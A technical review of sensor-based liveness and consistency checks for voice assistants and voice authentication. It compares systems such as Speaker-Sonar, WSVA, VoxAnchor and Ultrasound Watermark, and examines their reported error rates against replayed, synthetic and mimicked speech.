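Breathing can reveal a speaker even when they are sitting still. Pradhan, Sun and colleagues introduced REVOLT in *Combating Replay Attacks Against Voice Assistants* (2019). According to Zhang and colleagues, it uses Wi-Fi to measure the breathing rate. A resting adult takes a breath every three to five seconds, while a short command may last only one or two, so the breathing rate cannot show which words someone spoke. A stricter check could require the command to coincide with breathing out, as it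 does in normal speech. But people spend at least half their time breathing out, so a recording played at a random moment would often pass.

Ordinary Wi-Fi equipment can now measure breathing. NIST, the US standards agency, has worked on doing this with existing routers, and the Podium Institute (2026) describes VitalCSI, a prototype for monitoring athletes that measures breathing continuously with consumer-grade Wi-Fi. VitalCSI does not need a direct line of sight, because radio waves can pass through walls. This is useful for monitoring, but a voice authentication system could detect the breathing of someone in another room, so it would need a way to establish which room the person was in.

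### Comparing the direction of the person and the voice

Speaker-Sonar accepts a command only from the direction where it last detected a person moving. Lee and colleagues built it from a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer), a $45 loudspeaker and a $65 board with eight microphones, to resemble an ordinary smart speaker. The microphones are only 3.3 to 7.5 cm apart, too close to measure a person's distance accurately, so Speaker-Sonar measures only direction.

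The loudspeaker plays seven tones at once, 400 Hz apart, between 18 and 20.4 kHz. Several tones make it easier to locate movement in a room full of echoes, but too many make the loudspeaker produce audible noise. The spacing leaves room for Doppler shifts. Someone walking at 1 m/s shifts a 19 kHz tone by about 111 Hz. Lee and colleagues give 155.7 Hz, but their own formula gives that figure for 1.4 m/s. Both shifts are small enough that the echoes of neighbouring tones do not overlap.

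While nothing moves, the software stores the spectrum of the room's echoes. When something moves, the software subtracts the stored spectrum, deletes the frequencies closest to each tone and amplifies what remains. It compares the echo's arrival times across all 28 pairs of microphones to find the direction. A walking person's arms and body can span 20 to 30 degrees when seen from a metre away, so the software combines four successive measurements into a range of angles. It finds the direction of the voice in the same way, using the audible part of the recording. If the voice comes from within the range, Speaker-Sonar accepts the command. Otherwise it rejects the command and sends the owner an alert with the time and direction.

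Speaker-Sonar registers movement only if it shifts a tone by at least four frequency steps of 11.7 Hz each. This corresponds to a speed of about 0.42 m/s, in line with the 0.4 m/s that Lee and colleagues report. Speaker-Sonar can follow someone across a room, but lips and jaws usually move much more slowly than this during speech, so it provides no evidence that the person's mouth moved.

Speaker-Sonar also loses track of people who sit still. To avoid making them wave before every command, it remembers their last direction until it detects them leaving or until five minutes pass without even a small movement. It detects a departure from the echo, which drops in frequency and weakens as the person moves away. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss someone who leaves slowly along a curved path. It could then keep accepting commands from that person's last direction for several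 minutes after they have gone.

### How Speaker-Sonar performed

The researchers first tested Speaker-Sonar themselves in a living room. They walked up to it, walked past it or sat down beside it, and repeated each test 100 times. In the attacks, the loudspeaker was 135 degrees away from the user, as seen from the device. The ranges below cover all three movements.

| Distance | Genuine commands accepted | Loudspeaker commands rejected |
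|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 93% | 97% to 98% |
| 1 m | 90% to 97% | 95% to 97% |
| 1.5 m | 92% to 95% | 95% |
| 2 m | 89% to 90% | 92% to 95% |
| 2.5 m | 20% to 38% | 24% to 40% |
| 3 m | 12% to 20% | 18% to 25% |

These figures average to a false acceptance rate of 4.5% and a false rejection rate of 7.3% at distances up to 2 m. Eleven volunteers then repeated the tests at 1 to 2 m, with similar results. Speaker-Sonar accepted 90% to 96% of their commands and rejected 94% to 98% of the attacks.

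Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse beyond 2 m to a weak signal. That explains why Speaker-Sonar refused genuine commands, but not why it let attacks through. It was designed to reject every command when it could not find anyone, yet at 2.5 m it seems to have accepted at least 60% of the attacks. Perhaps the researchers counted a rejection as correct only if the software had also located the user. If not, Speaker-Sonar is much less safe beyond 2 m than its design implies.

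An angle of 135 degrees is also fairly easy to detect. In a separate test, Speaker-Sonar rejected over 90% of attacks when the loudspeaker was at least 20 degrees away from the user, and about 80% when it was 10 degrees away. At 2 m, 20 degrees puts the loudspeaker about 70 cm to one side of the user, and 10 degrees puts it about 35 cm to one side. A television across the room would usually be further to one side than that, but a phone on the arm of the sofa might not be.

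The most realistic trials used four loudspeakers around the room and an attacker next door who could not see the user. Speaker-Sonar rejected all 50 commands the attacker sent while nobody was within range, and all 50 sent while the user kept moving. In a third trial, which lasted an hour, the user spent half an hour in the room and the attacker could send up to 120 commands, none of which succeeded. How far these results apply to other homes depends on where people sit and where their loudspeakers are.

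Ordinary clutter made little difference as long as nothing blocked the path between the device and the user. Other people are more of a problem, because Speaker-Sonar accepts a voice from any direction in which someone has moved. If three people each covered 30 degrees, it would accept voices from a quarter of the circle. The software discards movement near the floor to avoid detecting pets and robot vacuum cleaners. The device also has to play its tones constantly, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this could disturb pets.

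### Matching mouth movements with Wi-Fi

*WiVo* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used Wi-Fi to check whether a mouth moved in a way that matched the command. With six participants, it detected 99% of live speakers at a false acceptance rate of 1%. Meng, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested an improved version, WSVA, also on six people.

Mouth movements are hard to detect with Wi-Fi. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 cm. A jaw that moves 1 cm changes the length of a reflected path by 2 cm at most, which shifts that path's phase by less than 60 degrees. If the path carries 2% of the signal's strength, the total received signal changes by less than 2%. Wi-Fi also does not detect the vibration of the vocal folds.

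WSVA therefore does not try to read lips. It sorts speech sounds into four mouth shapes: wide open as in "bar", a grin as in "base", rounded as in "saw" and a pout as in "shoe". Like VoiceGesture, it uses speech recognition to split the command into sounds and cuts its own measurements at the same moments. The sounds determine which shapes to expect: "open", for example, needs a rounded shape and then a grin. WSVA makes two comparisons:

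- For each word, it checks whether the outline of the Wi-Fi signal's spectrogram rises and falls with the outline of the voice's.
- For each mouth shape, it compares the Wi-Fi signal with samples the user recorded earlier, ten for each of the four shapes.

It then multiplies the average word score by the score of every mouth shape. None of these scores can exceed 1, so longer commands tend to get lower combined scores. If every shape scored 0.8, four shapes would reduce the combined score to 41% of the word score, and eight would reduce it to 17%. A single threshold would therefore reject long commands more often. In the tests, accuracy rose slightly with more mouth shapes, from 97.5% to as much as 99.8%, but Meng and colleagues appear to have set a separate threshold for each length.

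### What the Wi-Fi tests covered

In the main test, each of the six volunteers spoke 150 commands with the antennas 20 cm from their mouth, and the researchers made 750 spoofing attempts against each volunteer. WSVA accepted 99.2% of genuine commands at a false acceptance rate of 1%.

One volunteer then tested WSVA from further away. With a false acceptance rate of 2%, it accepted over 99% of genuine commands at 50 cm, 98% at 1 m and 96% at 1.5 m, which is still a short distance in a living room. For the attacks, a loudspeaker replaced the volunteer, so presumably nobody's mouth was moving in front of the antennas.

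Putting a wooden board between the two antennas hardly affected the overall acceptance rate, which stayed above 99%, while an iron one reduced it to 92.7%. Both boards affected the mouth-shape comparison far more. On its own, it accepted only 56% of genuine commands with the wooden board and 36% with the iron one. The overall results must therefore have depended mostly on the word comparison, which is weaker evidence because it shows only that something moved in time with the words.

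Wi-Fi profiles also become outdated quickly. After 12 hours, WSVA still accepted over 99% of genuine commands with 1% false acceptance, but after 24 hours it accepted only 90.6%. Meng and colleagues suggest updating the profile during everyday use. They also found that people can form the same sound differently, and propose that family members agree on one way to form it. That seems demanding for a task as simple as turning on a light.

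WSVA uses Wi-Fi because it is common in smart homes, but the researchers took their measurements with a laboratory radio at 1,000 packets a second. They say some commercial devices adjust their transmission power, which makes the measurements less stable. When they connected WSVA to Amazon's Alexa and a Samsung smart-home system, it took an average of 4.8 seconds to respond, compared with 0.26 seconds in the main test. Most of the delay came from speech recognition and from moving data in and out of the analysis software. At the best threshold for this trial, WSVA accepted all 30 genuine commands and 5 of 150 attacks (3.3%).

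WSVA is poor at checking identity. When Meng and colleagues treated other people's live speech as an attack and allowed 2% of it through, WSVA accepted only 53.5% of the real user's commands. They advise against using it to verify identity, and suggest a secret mouth movement after each command as a possible defence.

WISE (Zhao et al., 2021) is meant to accept only users who are both live and authorised. While it receives a command, it sends out sensing signals and uses them to recognise the speaker's mouth movements. The design can work with different types of signal, not just Wi-Fi.

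### Combining a smart speaker's microphones

Smart speakers usually have several microphones, which can make up for some of the energy an echo loses. Zhang and colleagues tested this with VoiceGesture, their phone sonar, using a ring of six microphones with a seventh in the centre. An echo reaches each microphone at a slightly different time, so the software uses delay-and-sum beamforming, which shifts the recordings to line up the echoes and then adds them together.

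| Distance from the microphones | Accuracy with one microphone |
|---|---|
| 20 cm | 89.55% |
| 60 cm | 76.49% |
| 80 cm | 71.26% |
| 100 cm | 41.87% |

With the seven microphones combined, accuracy stayed above 98% at every distance, and was higher at 1 m than with a single microphone at 20 cm. Averaging out noise can't fully explain this. Adding seven recordings in step multiplies the echo's amplitude by seven and random noise by only √7, so the echo's energy rises sevenfold relative to the noise. But moving from 20 cm to 1 m cuts the echo's energy by a factor of 25 if only the return journey gets longer, and by a factor of 625 if the outward journey does too. Beamforming also suppresses sound from other directions, which might account for the rest of the improvement.

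Only one person took part, speaking three sentences ten times at each distance. Thirty attempts can only produce accuracies in steps of 3.3 percentage points, so a figure such as 41.87% must be based on something else, perhaps individual speech sounds. Zhang and colleagues describe no attacks in this experiment, so it is mainly evidence that the array can still pick up a genuine user's mouth at 1 m.

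A separate phone played the 20 kHz tone. In a real smart speaker, the loudspeaker would be a few centimetres from the microphones, and its direct sound would be much stronger than the echo from a face a metre away. The experiment doesn't show whether beamforming could overcome the direct sound as well.

### When the owner is home and a loudspeaker gives the command

All these checks should reject a command played in an empty house. The harder case is when a hijacked television plays "unlock the front door" while the owner is reading silently on the sofa. The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest.

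| Evidence | Longest range reported | Response to the television |
|---|---|---|
| A person is in the room (EchoSafe, VSButton, breathing checks) | 8 m, for VSButton | Accepts the command, though VSButton needs the owner to move |
| A person is where the voice came from (Speaker-Sonar) | 2 m | Usually rejects it, unless the television is nearly in line with the owner |
| A mouth moved as these words were spoken (WiVo and WSVA, VoiceGesture with an array) | 1.5 m, for WSVA | Should reject it, because the owner's mouth is still |

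Mouth movement is stronger evidence of a live speaker than a body's presence, but sensors can only detect it at shorter range because a mouth reflects much less of the signal than a whole body and moves less. Detecting presence isn't enough here, because the owner is in the room but may not be the one speaking.

Speaker-Sonar is vulnerable to attacks from a device close to the owner. If the attacker controls the phone in the owner's hand, the command comes from the owner's direction. Lee and colleagues reply that the owner would probably hear the command and stop it. That is reasonable for a bank transfer that takes a minute to go through, but less so for a door that unlocks at once.

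If a television plays a command while the owner is talking to a friend, WSVA would have to detect that the owner's mouth movements don't match the command. Five mouth shapes in a row, each one of four types, can form 1,024 sequences (4⁵), so an accidental match should be rare if the system recognises each shape reliably. It often doesn't when an obstacle is in the way, and the published attacks don't include a nearby person saying something else.

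*HandLock* (2021) has the user confirm a command with a hand gesture, which the device senses with inaudible sound, so it doesn't need to interpret speech movements. Someone reading or chatting would be unlikely to make the right gesture by accident. The gesture adds a step, which people may accept for unlocking a door but probably not for playing a song.

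## Matching the words heard to the movements sensed

An impostor can pass both a liveness check and a voice check by talking to a device while it receives someone else's replayed or injected voice, because neither check compares the voice with the person talking. Cross-modal consistency checks address this by testing whether the recorded speech matches the body movement measured at the same time.

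The idea predates modern voice cloning. Bredin, Miguel and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting replay attacks in audiovisual identity verification*, correlated speech with the speaker's lip movements on video. Their method had an EER of 0% in the simplest test and 35% in a harder one. VAuth later applied the idea to a worn accelerometer, and WSVA applied it to Wi-Fi. Newer systems rely less on fixed formulas and more on neural networks trained to recognize which sounds and movements belong together.

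### Learning from matched and mismatched pairs

Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *VoxAnchor* that simple correlation is not enough to detect edited speech. They recorded people with a microphone and a radar aimed at the throat, then edited the sound. Deleting a sentence sharply lowered the correlation between the two signals, but replacing a sentence with another of similar rhythm did not, and changing single words had no effect.

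VoxAnchor therefore uses contrastive learning. One neural network turns a clip of sound into an embedding, and another does the same for the radar signal. During training, the software compares every sound clip in a batch with every radar clip. For each sound clip, it calculates

share = e^(s/κ) / Σ e^(sⱼ/κ)

where s is the cosine similarity between the sound clip and its own radar clip, sⱼ is its similarity to each radar clip in the batch in turn, and κ is a learned number that controls how much small differences count. Training adjusts the networks to bring this share as close to 1 as possible. Suppose a batch has four pairs and κ is 0.1. If the true pair scores 0.8 and the other three score 0.2, the share is 99%. If all four score the same, it is 25%. The software also makes the comparison the other way round, from radar to sound.

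A second training goal rewards embeddings that rise and fall together over time. Without it, VoxAnchor's EER rose from 1.7% to 3.8%. Without the contrastive goal, the EER was 48.4%, which is hardly better than guessing.

This kind of training needs no forged recordings, because any sound clip paired with the wrong radar clip can serve as a mismatched example. But random mismatches are fairly easy to recognise, since two unrelated clips usually differ in rhythm, pitch and loudness. Someone saying the right words at the right moment comes much closer to a true match.

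### How VoxAnchor scores a recording

VoxAnchor places a radar and a clip-on microphone side by side, 25 cm in front of the speaker. Like VocalPrint, it recovers the throat's vibration from the phase of the radar echo. The radar pauses briefly between groups of chirps, which would gradually shift the vibration signal out of step with the sound, so the software fills each pause by repeating the last measurement.

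The two devices have no shared clock, so the software finds the start of speech separately in each signal, at the point where the signal's strength stays above a threshold for at least 10 ms. It keeps the 20 ms before that point to avoid cutting off a soft consonant, then lines up the two starts. This works without special hardware, but it discards any difference between when the throat began moving and when the voice began, which could have been a sign of forgery.

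VoxAnchor then converts both signals to spectrograms and divides them into 300 ms segments, each about the length of a short word. After the networks process a segment, a further stage combines details from each stream with the other. The coherence score is the cosine similarity between the two final embeddings. A low score suggests that the sound and the vibration did not come from the same speech. The software judges a whole sentence by a majority vote of its segments.

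### Edited words and replayed recordings

The 21 volunteers read four standard passages. VoxAnchor had an overall EER of 1.7% when it had to distinguish true pairs from random mismatches. Han and colleagues then deleted or replaced single words, choosing replacements of similar length, and compared VoxAnchor with other detectors:

| Edit to one word | VoxAnchor EER | Best audio-only detector | Lip movements on video |
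|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 3.0% | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Replaced with another speaker's word | 4.2% | 18.8% | 12.1% |
| Replaced with the same speaker's word | 4.7% | 32.7% | 18.7% |

The benefit is clearest in the last row. A word cut from another recording of the same person is real speech in the right voice, so an audio-only detector can detect little except the join.

Even a low error rate can cause many false alarms in a long recording. A minute of speech contains 200 segments, so if 4% of genuine segments scored too low, about eight would look edited. At the threshold Han and colleagues chose, VoxAnchor accepted under 2% of word edits but only about 93% of genuine samples in the two replacement tests.

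The main tests used the same speakers for training and testing. When the researchers tested on groups of four speakers left out of training, results were similar. The EER for deleted words was about 2%, lower than for familiar speakers. The system should not do better on new speakers, so differences of about a percentage point probably mean little.

Han and colleagues may slightly overstate VoxAnchor's ability to verify what was spoken. In Lenz and colleagues' model, the neck's movement carries information about pitch and the timing of voiced sounds but little about the shape of the mouth. That information is evidently enough to detect most randomly chosen replacements, but it may not be enough to detect "bad" in place of "bed", or a swap between [s] and [t], which are both made without vibrating the vocal folds. Han and colleagues argue that the surrounding sounds would reveal such a change,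 but they did not test edits to single consonants.

In the replay tests, a loudspeaker replaced the person speaking at 25 cm. VoxAnchor accepted under 5% of replayed recordings at each of three volumes, almost no synthetic speech, and over 97% of genuine speech. Ozturk and colleagues found that the throat damps high frequencies. A loudspeaker does not, so its vibration matches the sound more closely than a throat's does. Han and colleagues attribute the rejections to this difference, although their design gives the radar's high frequencies the least weight. The difference also does not explain why synthetic speech was accepted less often than recordings from the same loudspeaker. The model may be responding to the quality of the voice as well.

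### Where the match breaks down

| Condition | VoxAnchor's EER |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 cm away | under 5% |
| 1 m away | over 30% |
| Up to 30 degrees to one side | 10% or less |
| 45 degrees | 20.9% |
| 60 degrees | 40.8% |
| Slight head turns | about 4.1% |
| Moderate torso movement | about 5.5% |
| Vigorous arm movement | 22.8% |
| Loud background noise | 17.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so VoxAnchor is of little use at 60 degrees. The arms are a problem mainly because they block the radar's view of the throat. VocalPrint recognised people at several metres with a similar radar, which suggests that matching individual words needs a cleaner signal than recognising a familiar throat.

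Noise barely affected VocalPrint, but it matters here because a consistency check needs two clean signals. In the last row, the speech was only about three times as powerful as the noise. Han and colleagues intend VoxAnchor for people who sit close to a device, such as candidates in an online oral exam. They consider its short range a privacy benefit because it excludes bystanders.

### Carrying the evidence through a phone call

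VoxAnchor needs both signals in one place. During a phone call, the person who needs protection is at the other end and usually receives only the audible voice. Ultrasound Watermark, the system that Hao and colleagues designed for this situation, hides evidence of the caller's mouth movements in the voice itself. Both people need the app, which works in four steps:

1. **Sensing.** The caller's phone plays six tones at once, spaced 300 Hz apart from 20 to 21.5 kHz. Its microphone records the voice along with the echoes from the face.
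2. **Tracking.** For each tone, the software measures how the echo's phase and strength change from moment to moment.
3. **Marking.** A neural network combines these changes with the speech to produce a watermark, a faint sound that the app adds to the outgoing voice.
4. **Checking.** The receiving phone estimates, moment by moment, whether the voice carries a valid watermark. The proportion of moments that pass becomes a confidence score on the screen.

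If a lip moves 1 mm towards the phone, the phase of a 20 kHz echo shifts by about 42 degrees. Tracking this shift avoids the long analysis window that limited VoiceGesture, although echoes from different parts of the face still overlap.

In the marking step, the network represents the speech as a set of numbers, h, and uses the movement to rescale and shift them:

z = (1 + γ)h + β

The movement determines γ and β, so the same words spoken with different movements give a different z. A decoder turns z into the watermark w, and the phone sends the voice plus αw. A larger α makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the voice more. Eight listeners found the marked speech about as intelligible as unmarked speech and noticed few flaws.

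The marking and checking networks train together on matched and mismatched pairs of speech and movement, with simulated call distortions applied between the two networks. The receiving phone never gets the movement data, so the checking network learns to recognise a mark that the caller's phone should produce only when speech and movement match. The process adds less than 200 ms of delay, and the phones tested, including some several years old, could keep up with live speech.

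### Someone else's mouth moving in time with the voice

Hao and colleagues used eight phones to record 22 speakers reading ten sentences typical of phone scams. With undistorted sound, the detector recognised 93% of genuine samples. The table gives the share of spoofed samples that the detector accepted.

| Movement paired with the spoofed voice | Replays accepted | Synthetic speech accepted |
|---|---|---|
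| None | 1% | 1% |
| Unrelated movement | 0% | 0% |
| Another speaker's movement for the same sentence | 37% | 30% |

The average across all six tests is about 12%, but an attacker would choose the method in the last row. Hao and colleagues attribute the high rates in that row to different people moving their mouths in similar ways when they say the same words. The detector has no profile of the caller, so it can only check whether the movement fits the speech, and another person's movement often fits.

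The researchers simulated these attacks by pairing a spoofed voice with another speaker's echoes from a separate recording, aligned at the start of the sentence. If one speaker talked faster, the voice and echoes would have drifted out of sync. A live impostor might follow the victim's voice more closely or lag behind it, so the acceptance rate for live attacks could be higher or lower.

Hao and colleagues also considered an impostor who talks live while software changes their voice into the victim's. This case is particularly important because the movement and the words come from the same act of speaking. They measured the conversion delay and argue that it would disrupt the match, but they did not measure how often the detector would accept the converted speech. Attacks designed against the detector itself had success rates ranging from under 5% with limited access to the detector to nearly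 100% with full knowledge of the model, though the effective methods were too slow for a live call.

Another test started with genuine two-second recordings and replaced part of the speech with synthetic audio, leaving the original movement in place. Ultrasound Watermark accepted 26% of samples when half the speech was synthetic and 30% when only a tenth was. Three audio-only detectors accepted between 91% and 100% of samples at one half, and all of them at one tenth. The 70% rejection rate at one tenth is surprising, because only 0.2 seconds had changed and the other 1.8 seconds still matched. Perhaps the change disturbs the watermark on either side of it. If so, the test measures sensitivity to joins in the audio more than the ability to match each word to its movement.

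### What call compression removes

Phone and internet calls compress speech by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, such as a faint watermark.

| Processing | Genuine watermarks recognised | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| None, MP3 compression or added noise | 93% | 1% |
| Echo | 80% | 2% |
| Removing sound below 300 Hz and above 8 kHz | 29% | 3% |
| Removing sound below 500 Hz | 2% | 4% |
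| AAC compression | 1% | 1% |

The two filtering results suggest that much of the watermark lies at low frequencies. Traditional telephone lines carry little below about 300 Hz, so they might remove most of it. Compression with AAC, a common audio format, destroyed the watermark even though the training included AAC.

A separate experiment tested the detector on audio compressed for calls. It recognised 98% of watermarks with G.711, a long-established telephone standard, and 97% at 96 kilobits per second with Opus, which many internet calls use. These figures come from a more lenient setting, at which the detector accepted 19% of fakes even without compression. With Opus at 48 kilobits per second, it accepted 8% of genuine watermarks and 50% of fakes. Voice calls often use Opus at even lower rates.

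In an eight-day trial, five people made live internet calls through the app while holding the phone naturally, and the app detected the watermark in every session. An app that controls both ends of a call can choose light compression, but not for calls that pass through an ordinary phone network.

### Learning one person's face

*F2Key* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the case that Hao and colleagues assembled from recordings. The system uses headphones with a microphone on an arm near the mouth. One earpiece plays rapid sweeps from 15 to 20 kHz, and a spacer under the ear pad lets some of the sound escape across the face to the microphone. Mouth and cheek movements change how the sound travels.

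F2Key uses a separate model for each user to predict the spectrogram of the speech from these changes. A second network compares the prediction with the speech the microphone recorded. If someone else wears the headphones, the model applies the owner's relation between face and voice to a different face, so the prediction should be poor.

Twenty-six people each spoke 15 sentences 30 times, which took about 18 minutes. F2Key's EER was 2.7%. In the live attack, an impostor wore the headphones and silently mouthed the words while a recording of the owner played. Mouthing along gave impostors no measurable advantage, since F2Key accepted 4.74% of these attempts and 4.78% of attempts by impostors who simply spoke in their own voice.

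The participants included a pair of identical twins who could each unlock the other's iPhone with their face. One twin wore the headphones and mouthed a sentence while the other read it aloud, and F2Key accepted 24.5% of attempts. The twins' similar faces probably helped these attempts succeed, but so might the use of a live voice instead of a recording, and the two explanations cannot be separated with only one pair.

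Duan and colleagues did not test synthetic speech, because they considered real recordings of the owner a harder test. Like VoxAnchor, F2Key is sensitive to noise. In a test with three people, it accepted only 71.7% of genuine attempts when another person was talking nearby. Users who hear well may notice the sweeps, since many young adults can hear 15 kHz.

### Ultrasound that carries a copy of the voice

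In *Exploring Acoustic Reverse Nonlinearity Against Speech Forgery in Real-time Voice Applications* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues present Aegis, which works on ordinary phones and is meant to show that nobody has altered a recording. The phone plays a tone while its owner speaks. The tone's frequency rises and falls smoothly between 19 and 21 kHz, repeating every two seconds. Cutting or inserting a piece of the recording breaks this pattern.

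Aegis also relies on an imperfection in microphones. Besides recording the voice V and the ultrasound U, a microphone adds a small amount of their squared sum:

(V + U)² = V² + 2VU + U²

The middle term multiplies the voice by the tone, which places faint copies of the voice on either side of the tone. A 200 Hz component of speech and a 20 kHz tone produce copies at 19.8 and 20.2 kHz. In a pilot test, these copies had a correlation above 0.7 with the speech that caused them and below 0.12 with other speech.

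A loudspeaker playing a recording produces the same copies, so the copies link the ultrasound to the sound but not to a living mouth. Using the copies alone, Aegis was only 28.8% accurate against replays. A second network therefore compares the speech with echoes from the moving mouth, and Aegis accepts a voice sample only if both networks accept it.

Gao and colleagues tested Aegis with 28 people. Its accuracy was 98.9% against the hardest attack, which combined replayed speech with imitated mouth movements. But when Aegis was trained only on phones held in front of the mouth, its accuracy with a phone at the ear was 71.6%. Training on both positions raised this to about 97%.

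Aegis uses the phone's own loudspeaker and microphone, although Han and colleagues describe it as needing equipment that the user wears. Its main constraint is that the recording must preserve sound up to 22 kHz. If compression removes the ultrasound, Aegis treats the recording as invalid. Gao and colleagues state that Aegis is not for liveness detection or user authentication, so its accuracy does not measure how well a voice login would perform.

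### Is body movement hard to forge?

In *Beyond the Voice*, Ineza, Ullah and colleagues (2025) make the usual argument for a second signal, that forging two streams is harder than forging one and that people post recordings of their voices online but not measurements of their jaw movements. They attached motion sensors to helmet straps around the mouth and tested 43 people. The median EER was 1% or less, although 3 of the 32 people who spoke while seated had rates above 30%.

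This system recognises the wearer's way of moving but does not check whether the movement fits the words. An attacker would need convincing speech and convincing movement data, but the two would have to match only if the system also checked their consistency. The secrecy of the owner's movements protects only a system that recognises how the owner moves. Ultrasound Watermark does not do this, and about a third of the spoofed samples in its hardest test passed with a different person's movement. Movements are also not entirely secret, because public videos show people's faces as they talk. Ineza and colleagues therefore include an attacker who estimates the sensor readings from video.

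| System | Movement accompanying the victim's voice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound Watermark | Another speaker's, from a recording | 30% to 37% accepted |
| F2Key | An impostor mouthing silently, live | 4.74% accepted |
| F2Key | An identical twin mouthing silently, live | 24.5% accepted |
| Aegis | An imitation combined with replayed speech | 98.9% accuracy on genuine and forged samples |
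| VoxAnchor | Not tested with a live mimic | no figure |

There is strong evidence that these systems reject attacks with absent or unrelated movement, but much weaker evidence that they reject attacks in which the movement suits the words. F2Key may have done better than Ultrasound Watermark because it uses personal models. VoiceGesture, which also compares people with their own profile, had an EER of 1.21% against mimics. Aegis has no personal profile, but it compares the ultrasound directly with the speech, without passing the evidence through a faint audible mark. The attacks also differed, so the table can't be used to tell which design is best.

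Silent mouthing should fool throat sensing less easily than mouth sensing, because it moves the lips and jaw but does not vibrate the vocal folds. VoxAnchor should therefore find almost no matching vibration. An impostor would have to speak aloud, and a microphone in the same place would normally pick up their voice too. That protection weakens if the attacker can replace the microphone's signal. Han and colleagues assume that such an injection would leave the radar with only background noise, and they did not test it separately. Their edited recordings come closer to an injection made while someone is talking, but nobody in them was trying to match the forged words.

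Each design also assumes limits on what the attacker can do. VoxAnchor's designers trust the radar and exclude an attacker who replaces both streams with another matching pair. Hao and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot access the ultrasound sensing in the victim's call or reproduce the victim's own echoes. The attacker in *Beyond the Voice* feeds invented sensor readings into the system, which VoxAnchor's designers assume cannot happen with their radar.

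An attacker could also store genuine speech with the movement that produced it, and the two would still match when played back later. Hao and colleagues found a related weakness when they replayed watermarked speech and marked it again using another speaker's synchronised movement. The detector accepted 46% of these samples. The researchers suggest adding a code that changes with every call. Aegis can already carry the time and the phone's identity in its ultrasound, and VoxAnchor's design ties the radar evidence to one session. Codes like these can expose old material, but only if the attacker does not control the device that issues them.

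## How much the reported error rates show

Many of the systems described so far have headline results close to 99%, but these figures are a poor basis for ranking the systems because they come from different tests and often measure different things.

### When 99% means different things

| System | Headline result | What it measures | People | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceGesture | 99.3% accuracy | Apparently the share of all decisions that were correct | 21 | Replays and mimics, with the phone near the face |
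| VocalPrint | 98.5% balanced accuracy | Average of genuine samples accepted and impostor samples rejected | 41 | Other people speaking in their own voices, 20 cm from a radar |
| VoxAnchor | 1.7% EER | Error rate where both kinds of error are equal | 21 | Sound paired with the wrong radar signal, 25 cm away |
| AuthGlass | Over 96% accuracy | 100% minus the EER | 42 | Replays on and around a dummy head wearing the glasses |

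VocalPrint's figure was measured on live speakers, so a weakness against loudspeakers would not have lowered it. VoxAnchor's was measured on random mismatches, which are easier to detect than edited words. Neither figure can be used to predict how that system would do in the other's test.

A single paper can also report results at different thresholds. VoiceGesture's EER against replay was 1.26%. Both error rates are 1.26% at the EER threshold, so accuracy there must be 98.74%. The 99.3% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report presumably comes from a different threshold.

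Accuracy also depends on the ratio of genuine attempts to attacks in the test. Suppose a check accepts 99% of genuine attempts and catches 80% of attacks. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 89.5%. With 100 genuine attempts for every attack, its accuracy is 98.8%, although it still misses 20% of attacks.

Combining different attacks into one figure causes a similar problem. The introduction to ISO/IEC 30107-3 (ISO, 2023) gives an example in which two systems face ten types of attack. One detects nine types every time and never detects the tenth, for an overall rate of 90%. The other detects 85% of each type. The first has the better score but is less secure, because an attacker who discovers the tenth type can use it every time.

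At its equal error rate, VoiceGesture accepted about 13 of 1,000 replayed recordings. Earbuds played 300 of the 1,000. Zhang and colleagues do not report a separate error rate for earbuds, but if all 13 accepted replays came from them, that rate would be over 4%.

### Seven older methods on the same recordings

Running several methods on the same recordings removes many of these differences. AuthGlass (Xu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) did this for smart glasses, comparing seven older liveness methods with its own, AuthG-Live. It tests microphones and bone-conduction sensors, which pick up vibration through the skin and bone. It does not test radar or sonar.

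The glasses record 16 channels, from 14 microphones around the frame and a bone-conduction sensor in each nose pad. Each of the 42 participants said 15 short phrases, such as "Pay the bill", twice at each of three volumes, which gave 3,780 genuine recordings. For the attacks, the researchers put the glasses on a dummy head and played every recording through its mouth. They then replayed them all from a separate loudspeaker at six positions, 25 to 100 cm from the head.

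Several older methods were almost perfect when they had trained on the type of attack they faced. Xu and colleagues then trained each method on one type and tested it on the other six:

| Older method | What it checks | Against unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|
| VOID, and Ruiwen He's 2024 detector | Traces of a loudspeaker in the sound | The largest drops |
| BoneAuth | Similarity between sound and vibration | Fell from about 90% to 75% |
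| AirBone | Whether sound and vibration change together | About 50%, no better than guessing |
| Zhuohang Li's 2021 detector | Sound at several microphones | Fell by over 30 points at worst |
| CaField and VoShield | Differences between microphones | Smaller drops |

AirBone did no better against familiar attacks, although its developers had reported an EER of 1.1% for matching sound to vibration. Xu and colleagues explain that the attacker's sound also shook the nose-pad sensors, so the two signals matched even though nobody was speaking. In the original test, the vibration came from a living wearer and was unrelated to the sound. The new test also used phrases of only two to five words, while AirBone works on four-second clips, and Xu and colleagues had to adapt it to 16 channels. The new test was therefore not an exact repeat of the original, but it shows that a good result may reveal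 little about performance with a different sensor and attack.

Xu and colleagues think the methods that look for loudspeaker traces did badly because they had learned to recognise a particular device. That can't be the whole explanation, because six of the seven attack types used the same loudspeaker in different positions, so the device stayed the same in 30 of the 42 combinations of training and test attacks. Some of the near-perfect scores may also come from recognising the room, since the participants spoke in a conference room, while the researchers recorded the dummy-head attacks in a sound isolation room.

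AuthG-Live compares the timing and loudness of the voice at each microphone with the typical pattern for a wearer. Its accuracy was over 96% with the best seven-microphone layout. But when Xu and colleagues used only the microphones closest in position to those on two commercial products, accuracy against the dummy head fell to about 50%. With the four-microphone layout of Rokid's glasses, accuracy was also about 50% against a loudspeaker 25 cm in front.

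### Choices that flatter a system

Choosing a threshold on the test data makes a system look better than it would in use. This affects every EER, because the tester uses the test results to find the point where the two errors are equal. For example, Xu and colleagues say BoneAuth dropped to 75% partly because the best threshold differed from one attack to the next.

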